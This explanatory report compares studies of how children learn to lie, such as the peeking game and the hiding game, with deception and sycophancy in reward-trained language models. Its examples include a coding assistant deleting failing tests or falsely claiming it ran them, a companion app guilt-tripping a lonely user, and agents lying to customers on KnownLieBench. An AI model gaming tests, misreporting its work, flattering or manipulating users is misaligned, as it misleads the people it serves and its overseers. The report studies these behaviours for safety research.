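# How children learn to deceive and persuade, and what this predicts for reinforcement-trained AI

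## Deception, persuasion and reward: the terms and the comparison

Developmental psychologists study how people's abilities and habits change as they grow up, and have long studied how children learn to deceive and persuade others. Researchers leave children alone with a forbidden toy, offer them prizes for misdirecting an adult, or read them stories about honesty, and then record what the children say and do. Reward is central to many of these experiments, because a child can gain something by lying or lose something by confessing.

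Reward also shapes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on text and then adjust them so that answers with high scores become more likely. Some of these models flatter their users, mislead them or hide their own failures. The experiments on children began several decades before those on the models, and their results might predict something about how the models behave.

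Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, delivered the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports part of the reasoning that Christiano shared with his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton: training gives a model an incentive to score highly, which is different from teaching it to help people. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex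 tasks, which is evidence against any theory that predicts only more cheating.

### Misleading people and influencing them

| Term | Meaning | In the nursery | From a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Acting so that someone comes to believe, or goes on believing, what the deceiver takes to be false | A girl pushes the pieces of a cup behind the sofa so that her father will think it is still in the cupboard | A coding assistant deletes a failing test so that the programmer will think the code works |
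| Lie | A statement that the speaker believes false and wants the hearer to believe | "I didn't eat it," says a boy who ate the biscuit | The assistant reports that it ran the tests, when it ran none |
| White lie | A lie that the speaker tells to be polite or to spare someone's feelings | A child tells her aunt that the scratchy jumper is lovely | The chatbot tells a nervous poet that a poem is moving, after marking the same poem down for a stranger |
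| Persuasion | Changing what another person believes, wants or does by communicating with them, honestly or not | "It's Saturday tomorrow, so can I stay up?" | The chatbot sets out the evidence for a vaccine and the reader books an appointment |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by exploiting a weakness or hiding its aim, where persuasion could give open reasons | "If you loved me you'd let me" | A companion app tells a lonely user how sad it will be if she logs off |

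This report uses "lie" and "deception" in senses close to those that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats as traditional, though the entry notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted. A lie requires a statement, but a person can also deceive by staying silent or by saying something true. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

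On the traditional definition, deception has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. A three-year-old who denies touching the jam while it is on her chin has lied but deceived no one. Experimenters who count children's lies are therefore counting attempts to deceive, whether or not they succeed. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person can lie without even hoping to be believed, and it is hard to say whether this child hopes to be. White lies are lies in the full sense, unlike formulas such as "Madam is not at home", which callers understand as a polite refusal.

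It is hard to apply any of this to a chatbot, because we would have to know what the chatbot "takes to be false". Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem in *AI Deception*, a long survey of the field, by drawing on the study of animal signals. On their definition, an AI system deceives when its output leads a receiver to a belief that doesn't match the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the system or could do so. This definition doesn't require intention, but someone still has to establish what the system itself believes.

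A workable test is whether the model answers correctly when nothing is at stake. If it gives one user the correct date of a battle but confirms the wrong date to another who has just proudly stated it, ignorance is a poor explanation. A reference it invents because it has no real one to offer is a hallucination, an error with no strategy behind it. Chen and colleagues would reclassify such errors as deception only when they become more frequent where they benefit the model, recur reliably in similar situations, and demonstrably change the receiver's beliefs and actions.

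The meaning of "persuasion" is less settled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts any influence aimed at a person's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. It treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) also uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term. This wide sense suits children, who do not sort their methods into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

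A definition of manipulation should cover both exploiting vulnerabilities and obscuring intentions, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) mentions both. Some philosophers define manipulation simply as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this leaves out nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss. For example, a child who wails in a supermarket queue exploits her father's embarrassment without hiding anything. The border between manipulation and honest persuasion remains disputed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, and some cases below are borderline.

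Across nine experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds.

### Two skills behind a good lie

To mislead someone on purpose, a child has to keep track of what that person believes. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, including when their beliefs are false. The usual test is the false-belief task, and *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* gives the best-known version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Children who can represent Sally's mistaken belief say the basket, while those who consider only where the marble is say the box.

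According to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, three-year-olds have said the box across hundreds of replications. From about four, most children begin to say the basket, but the change doesn't happen at a fixed age. *False belief understanding and "cool" inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children* used a task with Smarties, a familiar sweet, and asked children about their own earlier belief and about another person's. Only 38% of four-year-olds answered the second question correctly, compared with 19% of three-year-olds. Part of the difficulty may lie in the test, because a child who knows where the marble is may find it hard to set that knowledge aside. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* found that younger children did as well as older ones when the task didn't require this.

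The other skill is self-control, which relies on executive function, chiefly the abilities to hold back a first response and keep information in mind. In the day-night task, a child must say "night" when shown a picture of the sun and "day" when shown a picture of the moon and stars. *Age-related trends of inhibitory control in Stroop-like big–small task* separates two demands in this kind of task, suppressing the name that comes to mind and producing the one that the rule requires. The version in *A randomized controlled trial of HighScope's teacher professional learning* has 14 test cards and gives two points for a correct answer, one for an answer that the child corrects, and none for a wrong one.

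Lying seems very similar to this game, because the true answer comes to mind first and the liar has to hold it back and say something else. The peeking game can test whether children who do well at such tasks lie more. In it, an adult tells a child not to look at a toy, leaves the room and later asks whether the child looked.

### Reinforcement, punishment and extinction

Children need certain skills to lie, but the consequences of a lie strongly affect whether they tell another. Psychologists define reinforcement by its effect, as any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, whether or not anyone intended that. Suppose a toddler shouts at dinner, her father looks up from his phone to tell her off, and the next evening she shouts more. The telling-off reinforced her shouting because it gave her the attention she wanted.

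Escaping something unpleasant can also reinforce behaviour. If a boy denies drawing on the wall and escapes a scolding, he becomes more likely to deny things in future. This is called negative reinforcement, and people often confuse it with punishment, which makes the behaviour before it less frequent. Punishment is also defined by its effect, so a penalty that doesn't reduce the behaviour is not punishment in this sense, however much the child dislikes it.

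Extinction is the decline of a behaviour after its reinforcement stops. If the father ignores the shouting every time, it should die away, though it may well get louder first. If he gives in one evening out of five, it should last much longer, because occasional reinforcement makes a behaviour slower to extinguish.

### How reward shapes a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous quantity of human writing and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The developer does not reward honesty or tact at this stage, but the writing is full of people who lie, flatter, haggle and confess. So, unlike a toddler, the model can already continue scenes of all these kinds before anyone scores its answers.

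Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes afterwards. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model on many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. This is the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the formula that usually connects scores with choices, the Bradley-Terry model. For answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

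P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, A is a clear explanation and B is a muddled one, and raters choose A three times out of four. The formula fits when A scores 1.1 points more than B, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)) is 0.75. Only the gap matters. Scores of 1.1 and 0 describe the raters exactly as well as scores of 101.1 and 100.

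In the last step the developer optimises the chatbot itself against the reward model. Researchers call the chatbot in training the policy, and treat it as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The developer aims for a high average score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues solve the idealised version of this problem exactly, by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(β × r) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's score from the reward model, and β (beta) is how strongly the developer optimises for that score.

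If the starting policy gives each of the two explanations of the sky half the time, and we ignore all other answers, the clear answer's share rises to 75% with β at 1, the same as its share of the raters' votes. With β at 2 it rises to 90%, so a moderate preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. This is welcome when raters prefer clarity, but less so when they favor agreement, which is how RLHF can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The starting probability also matters, because an answer the policy almost never gives at first may stay rare even if it scores highly.

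The terms used for children's learning fit this procedure only loosely. A high score works like reinforcement, but adding ten points to every score does not change the solution. No zero point therefore separates reward from punishment, and an answer becomes less likely whenever competing answers score better. Extinction, the tendency of a child's habit to fade when it is no longer rewarded, fits even less well, because a model whose weights stay fixed after release will keep its habits indefinitely without reward.

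Scores can come from paid raters, users or automatic checks, and the source affects what the model learns. Paid raters follow instructions and judge how good an answer seems, sometimes on subjects they know little about. Users judge answers to their own questions, about their own poem or quarrel for example, and give feedback by pressing a thumbs-up button or by coming back. Automatic checks don't rely on anyone's opinion, because a program runs the model's code against tests or verifies a proof line by line. Shapira and colleagues observe that a skewed reward means something different in each setting. An automatic check that rewards the wrong thing has been badly specified, whereas a reward model built on people's choices may reward the wrong thing because it accurately reflects their preferences.

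Automatic checks are prone to reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. OpenAI's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an early example, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Nobody came to believe anything false about the boat, so by the definitions above the agent hacked its reward without deceiving anyone. A coding assistant that rewrites the tests and then presents its program as sound has both hacked its reward and deceived someone.

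Developers have tried remedies including inoculation prompting and confessions. Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so that the behaviour does not spread to other settings. A confession, in AI training, is a separate report on the model's own conduct that is rewarded only for honesty.

### Comparing incentives and comparing mechanisms

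The more cautious of two ways to apply a result about children to models is to compare incentives, on the assumption that the same reward favours the same behaviour. In the hiding game, for instance, a child keeps a prize only by sending an adult to the wrong cup. If children learn to mislead under that rule, then a model that scores well only when its grader believes something false should come to cause false beliefs more often, provided that it sometimes does so at the start and that training reinforces whatever scores well. This comparison doesn't require the model to resemble a child internally.

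In the simplest cases, the child experiments seem unnecessary because the formula for the policy already implies the drift. They are more useful where the effect of a rule is hard to predict by reasoning alone, such as whether punishing lies produces fewer lies or just better ones. Even so, a comparison of incentives predicts only the direction of a change. It gives no reason to expect that the change will be as fast in AI as in children, or spread in the same way from one situation to another.

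The bold way is to compare mechanisms and claim that the same inner process is at work. Suppose children lie more skilfully once they can picture what an adult believes, and more capable models also mislead people more skilfully. To conclude that the models improve for the same reason is to claim that something in them does the job of theory of mind. Matching behaviour does not establish this much stronger claim.

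Psychologists have met the same problem with children in the false-belief task. A child could pass by following the crude rule that people who can't see a thing don't know where it is, and people who don't know get it wrong. The child would then correctly say that Sally, who did not see the marble move, will look in the wrong place, but would not have thought about her belief. Psychologists came to suspect this because children who start to pass the task at about four also start to fail an easier one, in which Sally watches the marble move, goes out and comes back. They now say that she will look in the old place, and they keep making this mistake until they are about eight. The crude rule would explain the mistake, since Sally cannot see the marble when she returns. The rival explanation is that the answer is so obvious that children suspect a trick.

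Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. They altered the easy task so that the question no longer seemed odd, and the children passed, even in conditions where a child using the crude rule should have failed. This supports the view that four-year-olds reason about beliefs, which the children's original correct answers could not have shown.

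The doubt is greater for models because their training text contains the story of Sally and her marble many times, so a correct answer may come more from that text than from any reasoning about Sally. A model may likewise have learned to lie simply by imitating human examples. Chen and colleagues list imitation of training data and badly designed rewards as separate sources of AI deception. They also argue that deception needs an incentive, the capability and something in the situation to trigger it. These conditions fit children's deception reasonably well too. The paper's conclusion that deception then follows "inevitably" is harder to accept, because other rewards can still suppress a behaviour that one reward favours. This may partly explain the fall in cheating that Cawley reported.

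Each of the following sections describes an experiment with children, states what it predicts for a reward-trained model and then gives the evidence from models. A researcher can test a prediction about incentives by changing the payoff and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. Testing a prediction about mechanisms is harder because, as with Sally, the researcher has to find a case in which the supposed inner process and simpler alternatives would produce different answers.

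## When children begin to lie, and which skills they need

Parents report deception in children who can barely talk. *The early deception survey (EDS)* (Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews, 2026) presents a questionnaire that asks parents which kinds of deception they have seen. In an exploratory first round, 130 parents reported 16 kinds in children under four, and the youngest child they described was eight months old. Two further rounds, with samples of 167 and 382, tested the questionnaire on children aged 10 to 47 months. Hoicka and colleagues estimate that a quarter of children deceive in at least one way by 10 months, half by 16 months, three-quarters by two years and nearly all by 38 months.

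These figures concern children's behaviour. The University of Bristol's press release *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* gives nearly the same ages, 10 and 17 months, for when children start to understand deception. Children can mislead people without that understanding. For example, a baby with no idea of what her father believes might still hide biscuits from him because she has found that they last longer behind the sofa.

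From the age of two, children mostly deceive through actions and very short answers. They pretend not to hear that it is time to tidy up, look into a forbidden bag when nobody seems to be watching, or shake their heads when a parent asks whether they ate the chocolate. By three they exaggerate ("I ate all my peas", after eating a quarter of them), blame a ghost for the missing chocolate, and complain that a brother hit them without mentioning that they hit him first. A child who leaves out that she hit first is managing what her parents believe. But a child who eats sweets under the table may only have learned that he loses sweets when an adult sees them. Reinforcement would then explain why he hides, without any need for theory of mind.

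Parents' reports have clear weaknesses as evidence. In a sample of 28, parents agreed strongly with each other about their child, but in a sample of ten they agreed poorly with the child's nursery teacher. The second sample is too small to be conclusive, and children may deceive more at home. A more serious problem is that the questionnaire scores were unrelated to how 85 children behaved in laboratory deception tasks. Younger and less educated parents also reported more deception, but it is unclear whether their children deceived more or they interpreted the same behaviour differently. The 10-month estimate is therefore best read as the age at which parents begin to see deception.

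### The peeking game, step by step

In a laboratory, a hidden camera records what the child did. *The Origins of Lying and Deception in Everyday Life* (Lewis, 2015) describes the first peeking game, which Lewis published with Stanger and Sullivan in 1989. They wanted a test that required very little speech. A toy the child had been told not to look at stood behind the child's back, and the experimenter stayed away for up to five minutes.

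Of 33 children between two and a half and three, 29 peeked. Among those 29, 38% admitted it, 38% denied it and 24% gave no answer. Lewis combines the last two groups and concludes that 62% deceived in some way. That figure is generous, since only the 38% who denied peeking told a lie, and a two-year-old may be silent because she is shy or did not understand the question.

In *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (2002), Talwar, Lee and colleagues turned the task into a guessing game with a prize and tested 123 children aged three to seven. The child sat facing away from the experimenter and identified toys by their sounds. Two were easy, such as a Buzz Lightyear figure that spoke his catchphrase. Before the third, an assistant called the experimenter away to the telephone. Before leaving, the experimenter put a Barney doll on the table, started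 its sound and reminded the child not to peek. She then shut the door loudly behind her. The sound was greeting-card music unrelated to Barney, so the child could hardly win the prize without looking.

A minute later she rattled the doorknob to give the child time to turn back, came in, covered the doll with a cloth and asked, "When I was gone, did you peek to see who it was?" She didn't know whether the child had peeked, but the video showed it afterwards.

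| Age | Children who peeked | Peekers who denied it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 4 | 19 of 22 (86%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| 5 | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 6 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| 7 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |

Peeking hardly changed with age, but lying more than doubled between the ages of three and four and then stayed high. Moral ignorance does not explain the increase, because older children were better at recognizing a lie and judged lying more harshly. When the experimenters told each child about Katy, who eats a sweet that her teacher has forbidden and then denies it, about three-quarters of the three-year-olds and all of the seven-year-olds correctly called her answer a lie.

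In 2013, Evans and Lee studied the youngest group more closely, testing 65 two- and three-year-olds. *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that 80% peeked. About a quarter of the two-year-olds lied about it, compared with 90% of the children older than 43 months. Overall, 40% of the peekers lied, according to CTV News' *Kids learn to lie as young as two, study finds*. The two studies differ on how common lying is at three, but in both it rises most steeply between three and four.

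Other samples show children getting better at resisting the toy as they get older. Lewis describes a later group of more than 180 children in which 35% of the six-year-olds did not peek, and every six-year-old who did peek denied it. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* reports an experiment on punishment in which 251 of 372 children peeked, with the likelihood of peeking falling slightly with each month of age.

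Lying does not keep rising after that. *Truthful but Misleading* reviews experiments in which children left alone with a quiz could look up the answers. In one, lying did not increase between the ages of 6 and 11. In another, 11- to 16-year-olds lied less often than 8- to 10-year-olds and were no better at keeping a lie going. Adolescents can work out what an adult believes, so something other than a lack of skill must be holding them back.

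Adults can also affect the first step, cheating, without meaning to. In 2017 Li Zhao, Gail Heyman, Lulu Chen and Kang Lee reported that three- and five-year-olds were more likely to cheat in a guessing game if an adult had called them smart than if the adult had praised them for doing well that time. One explanation is that a child with a reputation for being smart has more to lose from a wrong guess. The experiment measured cheating, though, and children who cheat more often don't necessarily lie about it more often.

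### How follow-up questions expose a lie

After a child denies looking, experimenters usually ask what the child thinks the toy is. The safe reply is "I don't know" or a plausible wrong guess, since a child who hadn't looked wouldn't know, but young liars tend to give the right answer. In McGill University's newspaper, Trum gives the example of a child who denies looking, says the toy is a red doggie and, when the adult asks why, explains, "Because I saw it!"

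In Evans and Lee's study, 76% of the lying toddlers named the toy. According to a PsyPost article, around 80% of lying three- and four-year-olds give themselves away, compared with about 70% of five-year-olds and about half of six- and seven-year-olds. This improvement is slow compared with the jump in denials, probably because the second answer is harder. A child only has to hold back "yes" to deny peeking, but to answer the next question without giving herself away, she has to work out what she would know if her denial were true and answer accordingly.

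Psychologists call this semantic leakage control. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that it depends on second-order theory of mind, the ability to think about what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Lying children have to consider what the adult thinks they know. In the paper's experiment with 196 children aged 9 to 11, those who better understood that two people can interpret the same thing differently were more likely to cheat, lie and keep the lie going.

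### Whether the youngest children mean to deceive

Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, raised doubt about whether toddlers answer reliably when asked if they peeked. Earlier studies could not address this because nearly all their toddlers had peeked. The researchers tested 252 Polish children aged two and a half with a toy in a box. Only 35% peeked while the experimenter turned her back and rummaged in a cupboard for half a minute. Of the 163 who did not peek, 65 (40%) said they had.

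These false confessions cast doubt on the honest ones. Toddlers tend to answer "yes" to adults, so a two-year-old peeker who says "yes" may be confessing or just agreeing. The "no" answers are doubtful as well. Among children who gave a clear answer, 12 of 37 peekers and 60 of 125 non-peekers said "no". "No" was somewhat more common when it was true, but the difference is too small to show that the 12 peekers were trying to deceive. The study's figure for lying, 27% of peekers, includes another 12 children who said nothing at first and then claimed not to know what was in the box.

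If these denials were deliberate, the children who made them should have shown more self-control than those who admitted peeking. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested self-control at eighteen months, two years and two and a half years, and found no difference between the groups at any age. Evans and Lee had found a difference in 2013, using a task in which children pointed to small pictures of fruit and ignored bigger ones. Białecka-Pikul's Polish sample was larger, but only about two dozen liars and truth-tellers completed the self-control test at two and a half, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

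Talwar and Lee divided lying into three stages. Primary lies, told before the age of four, may not be attempts to create a false belief. Secondary lies appear from four to seven, and tertiary lies come later. Some researchers had argued much earlier that children under four do deceive on purpose. *Small-scale deceit* (1989) tested 50 children between two and a half and five with a hide-and-seek board game and disputed the view that the youngest lack the necessary understanding. But when experiments ask children to misdirect a competitor, such as a robber puppet, three-year-olds have usually failed and four-year-olds have usually succeeded.

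### Teaching three-year-olds about other minds

Children improve at many skills between three and four, so the rise in lying over that year can't show which skill is responsible. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested one skill directly by teaching it to children and observing whether they began to lie.

The researchers started by finding children who did not lie. Each child chose a favourite sticker and could keep it only by winning ten sweets in the hiding game. Of the two cups, the experimenter always looked under the one the child pointed to, so a truthful child never won a sweet. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that 42 children, all about three years old, told the truth in all ten rounds and entered the experiment.

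The researchers randomly assigned the children to one of two kinds of training, each with six sessions on alternate days. In one exercise for the theory-of-mind group, a child guessed that a pencil box held pencils, then discovered that it held something else. The researcher then asked what another person would think was inside. The comparison group worked on physical concepts such as quantity. This controlled for the effects of attention, practice at answering questions and getting older during the training.

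The children who had learned about beliefs got better at theory-of-mind tasks and began to mislead the researcher consistently in the hiding game. The comparison group was significantly less likely to lie, and the difference lasted for more than a month. Both groups could win sweets from the start, yet none of the 42 children had lied in the first ten rounds. The children began to lie because their understanding changed, although children can also learn to mislead by winning and losing over many days.

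This is the best evidence that theory of mind contributes to lying, but the training combined several exercises, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The children may also have learned a crude rule instead of learning to think about beliefs, the same doubt that arose over Sally and her marble. Lee and his colleagues argue that mechanical memorising is unlikely because the effect lasted and appeared in an unfamiliar situation, but a crude rule could also last a month.

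### Weaker links in ordinary development

Outside the training study, the connection looks much weaker. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 Chinese children from an average age of 46 months and tested them three times, about four months apart. In ten rounds of the hiding game, the average number of lies rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and then 8.4. The first scores were so spread out that most children must have lied either nearly every time or hardly ever. Each child may have discovered the trick at a particular point and then kept using it.

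The share of children who passed a false-belief task rose over the same period from 10% to 51%. These figures don't fit the idea that a child must understand false beliefs before lying, because even if every child who passed the task at the last visit had lied in all ten rounds, those who failed it would still have averaged almost seven lies. The share who understood something easier, that a person who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it, rose from 33% to 89%, which matched the rise in lying much more closely.

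Zhao and colleagues then tested which abilities at one visit predicted more lying at the next, after allowing for age and vocabulary. The clearest predictor was understanding that other people can want different things, but 91% of the children already understood this at the first visit, so the result depends on about nine children who did not. Knowing who has seen what and being able to hold back a response both fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Understanding false beliefs and working memory did not predict more lying.

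Pooled results also show only a weak link between self-control and lying. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites a meta-analysis of 47 papers, with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19, that found a correlation of 0.13 between executive function and lying. Squaring that correlation shows that executive function is associated with less than 2% of the variation in lying. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues note that, in the same literature, executive function correlates more strongly with maintaining a lie than with telling one in the first place.

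The training experiment and these small correlations are compatible if children need only a certain level of these skills to lie. A three-year-old who doesn't understand that people can be ignorant will not think of sending the researcher to the wrong cup, so teaching him this makes a large difference. Once nearly all children have reached that level, further skill does little to predict who will lie. An earlier longitudinal study, which began when the children were over four and a half, found no relation between lying and either skill, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this was because nearly all of the children had already reached that level.

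Once children have the skills to lie, whether they do depends largely on what they expect to gain or lose. Prodan and colleagues describe school-age children as weighing these outcomes, so a child who has cheated may decide not to lie if the adult is likely to find out.

### What the pattern predicts for language models

If models resemble children in this respect, a better grasp of what people know and believe should make them able to lie, and incentives should then determine whether they do. A model able to mislead people would often be honest when it had nothing to gain, and would lie more when it had something to gain. Further skill would affect how well its lies hold up more than how often it lies.

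In 2024, when it was still news that models could deceive, Thilo Hagendorff gave ten models scenarios from psychology, including one with a burglar, and added phrases such as "you want to achieve X". According to *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025), these phrases prompted advanced models to make false recommendations. Larger models were better at creating false beliefs, which matched the pattern of ability seen in children. But the prompt supplied the aim, so the results revealed little about what a model would do without being given one.

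Researchers then had to separate lies from mistakes, as they had with the Polish toddlers. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, published in 2025 and run on 23 models, records what a model says it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its stated belief. Each test covers a single reply, so it doesn't include the follow-up questions that expose young children's lies.

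*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) goes further with a benchmark called KnownLieBench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent. Suppose a shop's written policy entitles a customer to a refund to her card. Before the conversation, the researchers neutrally ask the model whether she is entitled to it, and they score only the cases where it answers correctly. They then give the model a private business goal that favours keeping the money in the shop, without telling it to lie. If the model invents a rule about opened packages, it is lying, because it has already shown that it knows the policy.

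The customer is another AI model, which can look up the policy and challenge what the agent tells it. A lie counts only if a judge model finds the exact false sentence. Like the toddlers who never peeked, a control version in which the agent has no conflicting incentive shows how many false statements the model makes anyway. In another version, the researchers tell the agent to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. Comparing this version with the incentive version helps separate the model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so.

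Across 18 models, the agents lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations when they had only the incentive, and in 69% when they had the instruction. The rates varied widely, as these results with a distrustful customer show.

| Model | Lied with an incentive only | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
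| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit the prediction that the ability to lie is separate from the tendency to lie, because both lie readily when instructed to and seldom otherwise. The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are harder to interpret, because a model that declines an instruction to lie may still be able to carry it out. Both can probably tell what customers believe, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, used that skill in half of its conversations, so their honesty probably has another cause.

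The evidence supports the other half of the prediction less well. If several models face the same business goal and hardly ever lie, incentives alone don't determine whether a model lies. The incentive is also weaker than it looks. A child in the hiding game gets to eat the sweet, but the business goal is only a sentence in the model's instructions, and nothing happens to the model if it fails. The benchmark therefore measures how a trained model responds to someone else's goal. The experimenters didn't change the incentive that shaped the model, which was its score during training.

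The agents also didn't seem to adjust their lying to the risk of being caught. Among the 11 models that lied most, the lying rate stayed near 38% whether the customer was trusting or suspicious, although suspicious customers detected 72% of the lies and trusting ones 32%. The school-age children in Prodan's study might have been more hesitant to lie to suspicious customers. But nobody told the agents how trusting the customer was, so they would have had to infer it from the conversation.

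### Lies without any incentive

If models lied when they had nothing to gain, incentives would matter less than the childhood evidence implies. Wu and colleagues believe they found such lies in 16 models, using logic puzzles with invented names. They might tell a model that Ann can contact Ben, Ben can contact Cara, and Dev can contact Ella, and ask whether Ann can contact Ella. The correct answer is no, because no fact connects Cara to Dev. They then ask about a shorter link across the same gap, such as whether Cara can contact Dev.

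They use two scores. The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, which they treat as a sign that it knew about the gap. The intention score is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's success rate on complete chains and its success rate on chains of the same length with a gap. A model that answers 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones correctly has a ratio of 2 and a score of about 0.69. A positive score means that the model tends to invent connections, and a negative one that it tends to deny real ones. The researchers also ask every question in reverse ("cannot contact") and average the results, to cancel out any general preference for "yes".

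Both scores rose as the chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Wu and colleagues concede that neither score alone can establish deception, since a model could be guessing or hold a consistent false belief, but they argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of it.

A systematic mistake that appears only in hard problems would produce the same pattern. A pupil who adds 2 and 3 correctly but always forgets to carry when he adds 587 and 946 is wrong only on the hard question, and in a consistent direction, but nobody would call him a liar. In one of the study's own experiments, the researchers told two models that they had a strong intuition that a connection existed. The models shifted towards inventing connections, but their behaviour scores barely moved. If those scores measured lying, a reason to lie should have raised them. The puzzles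 show that errors grow with difficulty, but they don't establish that models lie for no reason.

### Training models to lie better

KnownLieBench also fine-tuned a few open-weight models, training them further on selected conversations, which comes closer to what happened to Ding's three-year-olds. Training on the most honest conversations significantly reduced lying under the business incentive. Training that favoured the company's interests did not increase lying by more than chance variation. This counts against the simplest version of the incentive prediction, though the experiment was small and longer training might have had more effect.

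When the researchers instead selected conversations for successful deception, the models told no more lies under the incentive than before, but their lies in the control conversations succeeded more often. An auditor who only counted lies would have missed this change. Ding's training had changed how often children lied because those children had not yet discovered lying. The models could already lie before the experiment, and the extra training affected how well their lies worked. Similarly, executive function in children has more to do with maintaining a lie than with telling it.

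## Learning to deceive by winning and losing

The three-year-olds in Ding and Wellman's 2015 experiment began to lie after lessons about what other people believe. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), Ding, Gail Heyman and their colleagues had children play the hiding game ten times a day for ten days without such lessons. The children had little to learn from except the treats they won and lost. Of the experiments on children, this one most resembles training a model by reinforcement.

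### Ten days of the hiding game

The children were just under three, at 34.7 months on average. Heyman says children usually work out how to deceive other people at about three and a half, so the researchers expected that most of these children had not yet done so.

Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better* describes the procedure used with just over 80 children at a preschool in eastern China. Each child chose a favourite treat from a basket and warmed up by guessing which of two cups the experimenter had hidden it in. Then they swapped roles, and the child hid the treat while the experimenter closed her eyes. She then asked where it was. She explained only that she would keep the treat if she found it and the child would keep it if she didn't, and nobody suggested pointing to the empty cup.

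| Group | Misled the adult on day 1 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learners | 35% of rounds | 100% from day 2 |
| Intermediate learners | 0% | 67% on day 4, 100% by day 8 |
| Slow learners | 0% | 41% by day 10 |
| All children | 12% | 50% on day 2, 64% on day 4, 84% on day 10 |

A child who pointed at random would mislead the adult half the time, so a rate of 12% means most children were reliably giving their treats away. The average on the second day was 50% because the fast learners were already winning every round while many others were still losing, not because the children were guessing. These averages imply that about a third of the children were fast learners and about a quarter were slow.

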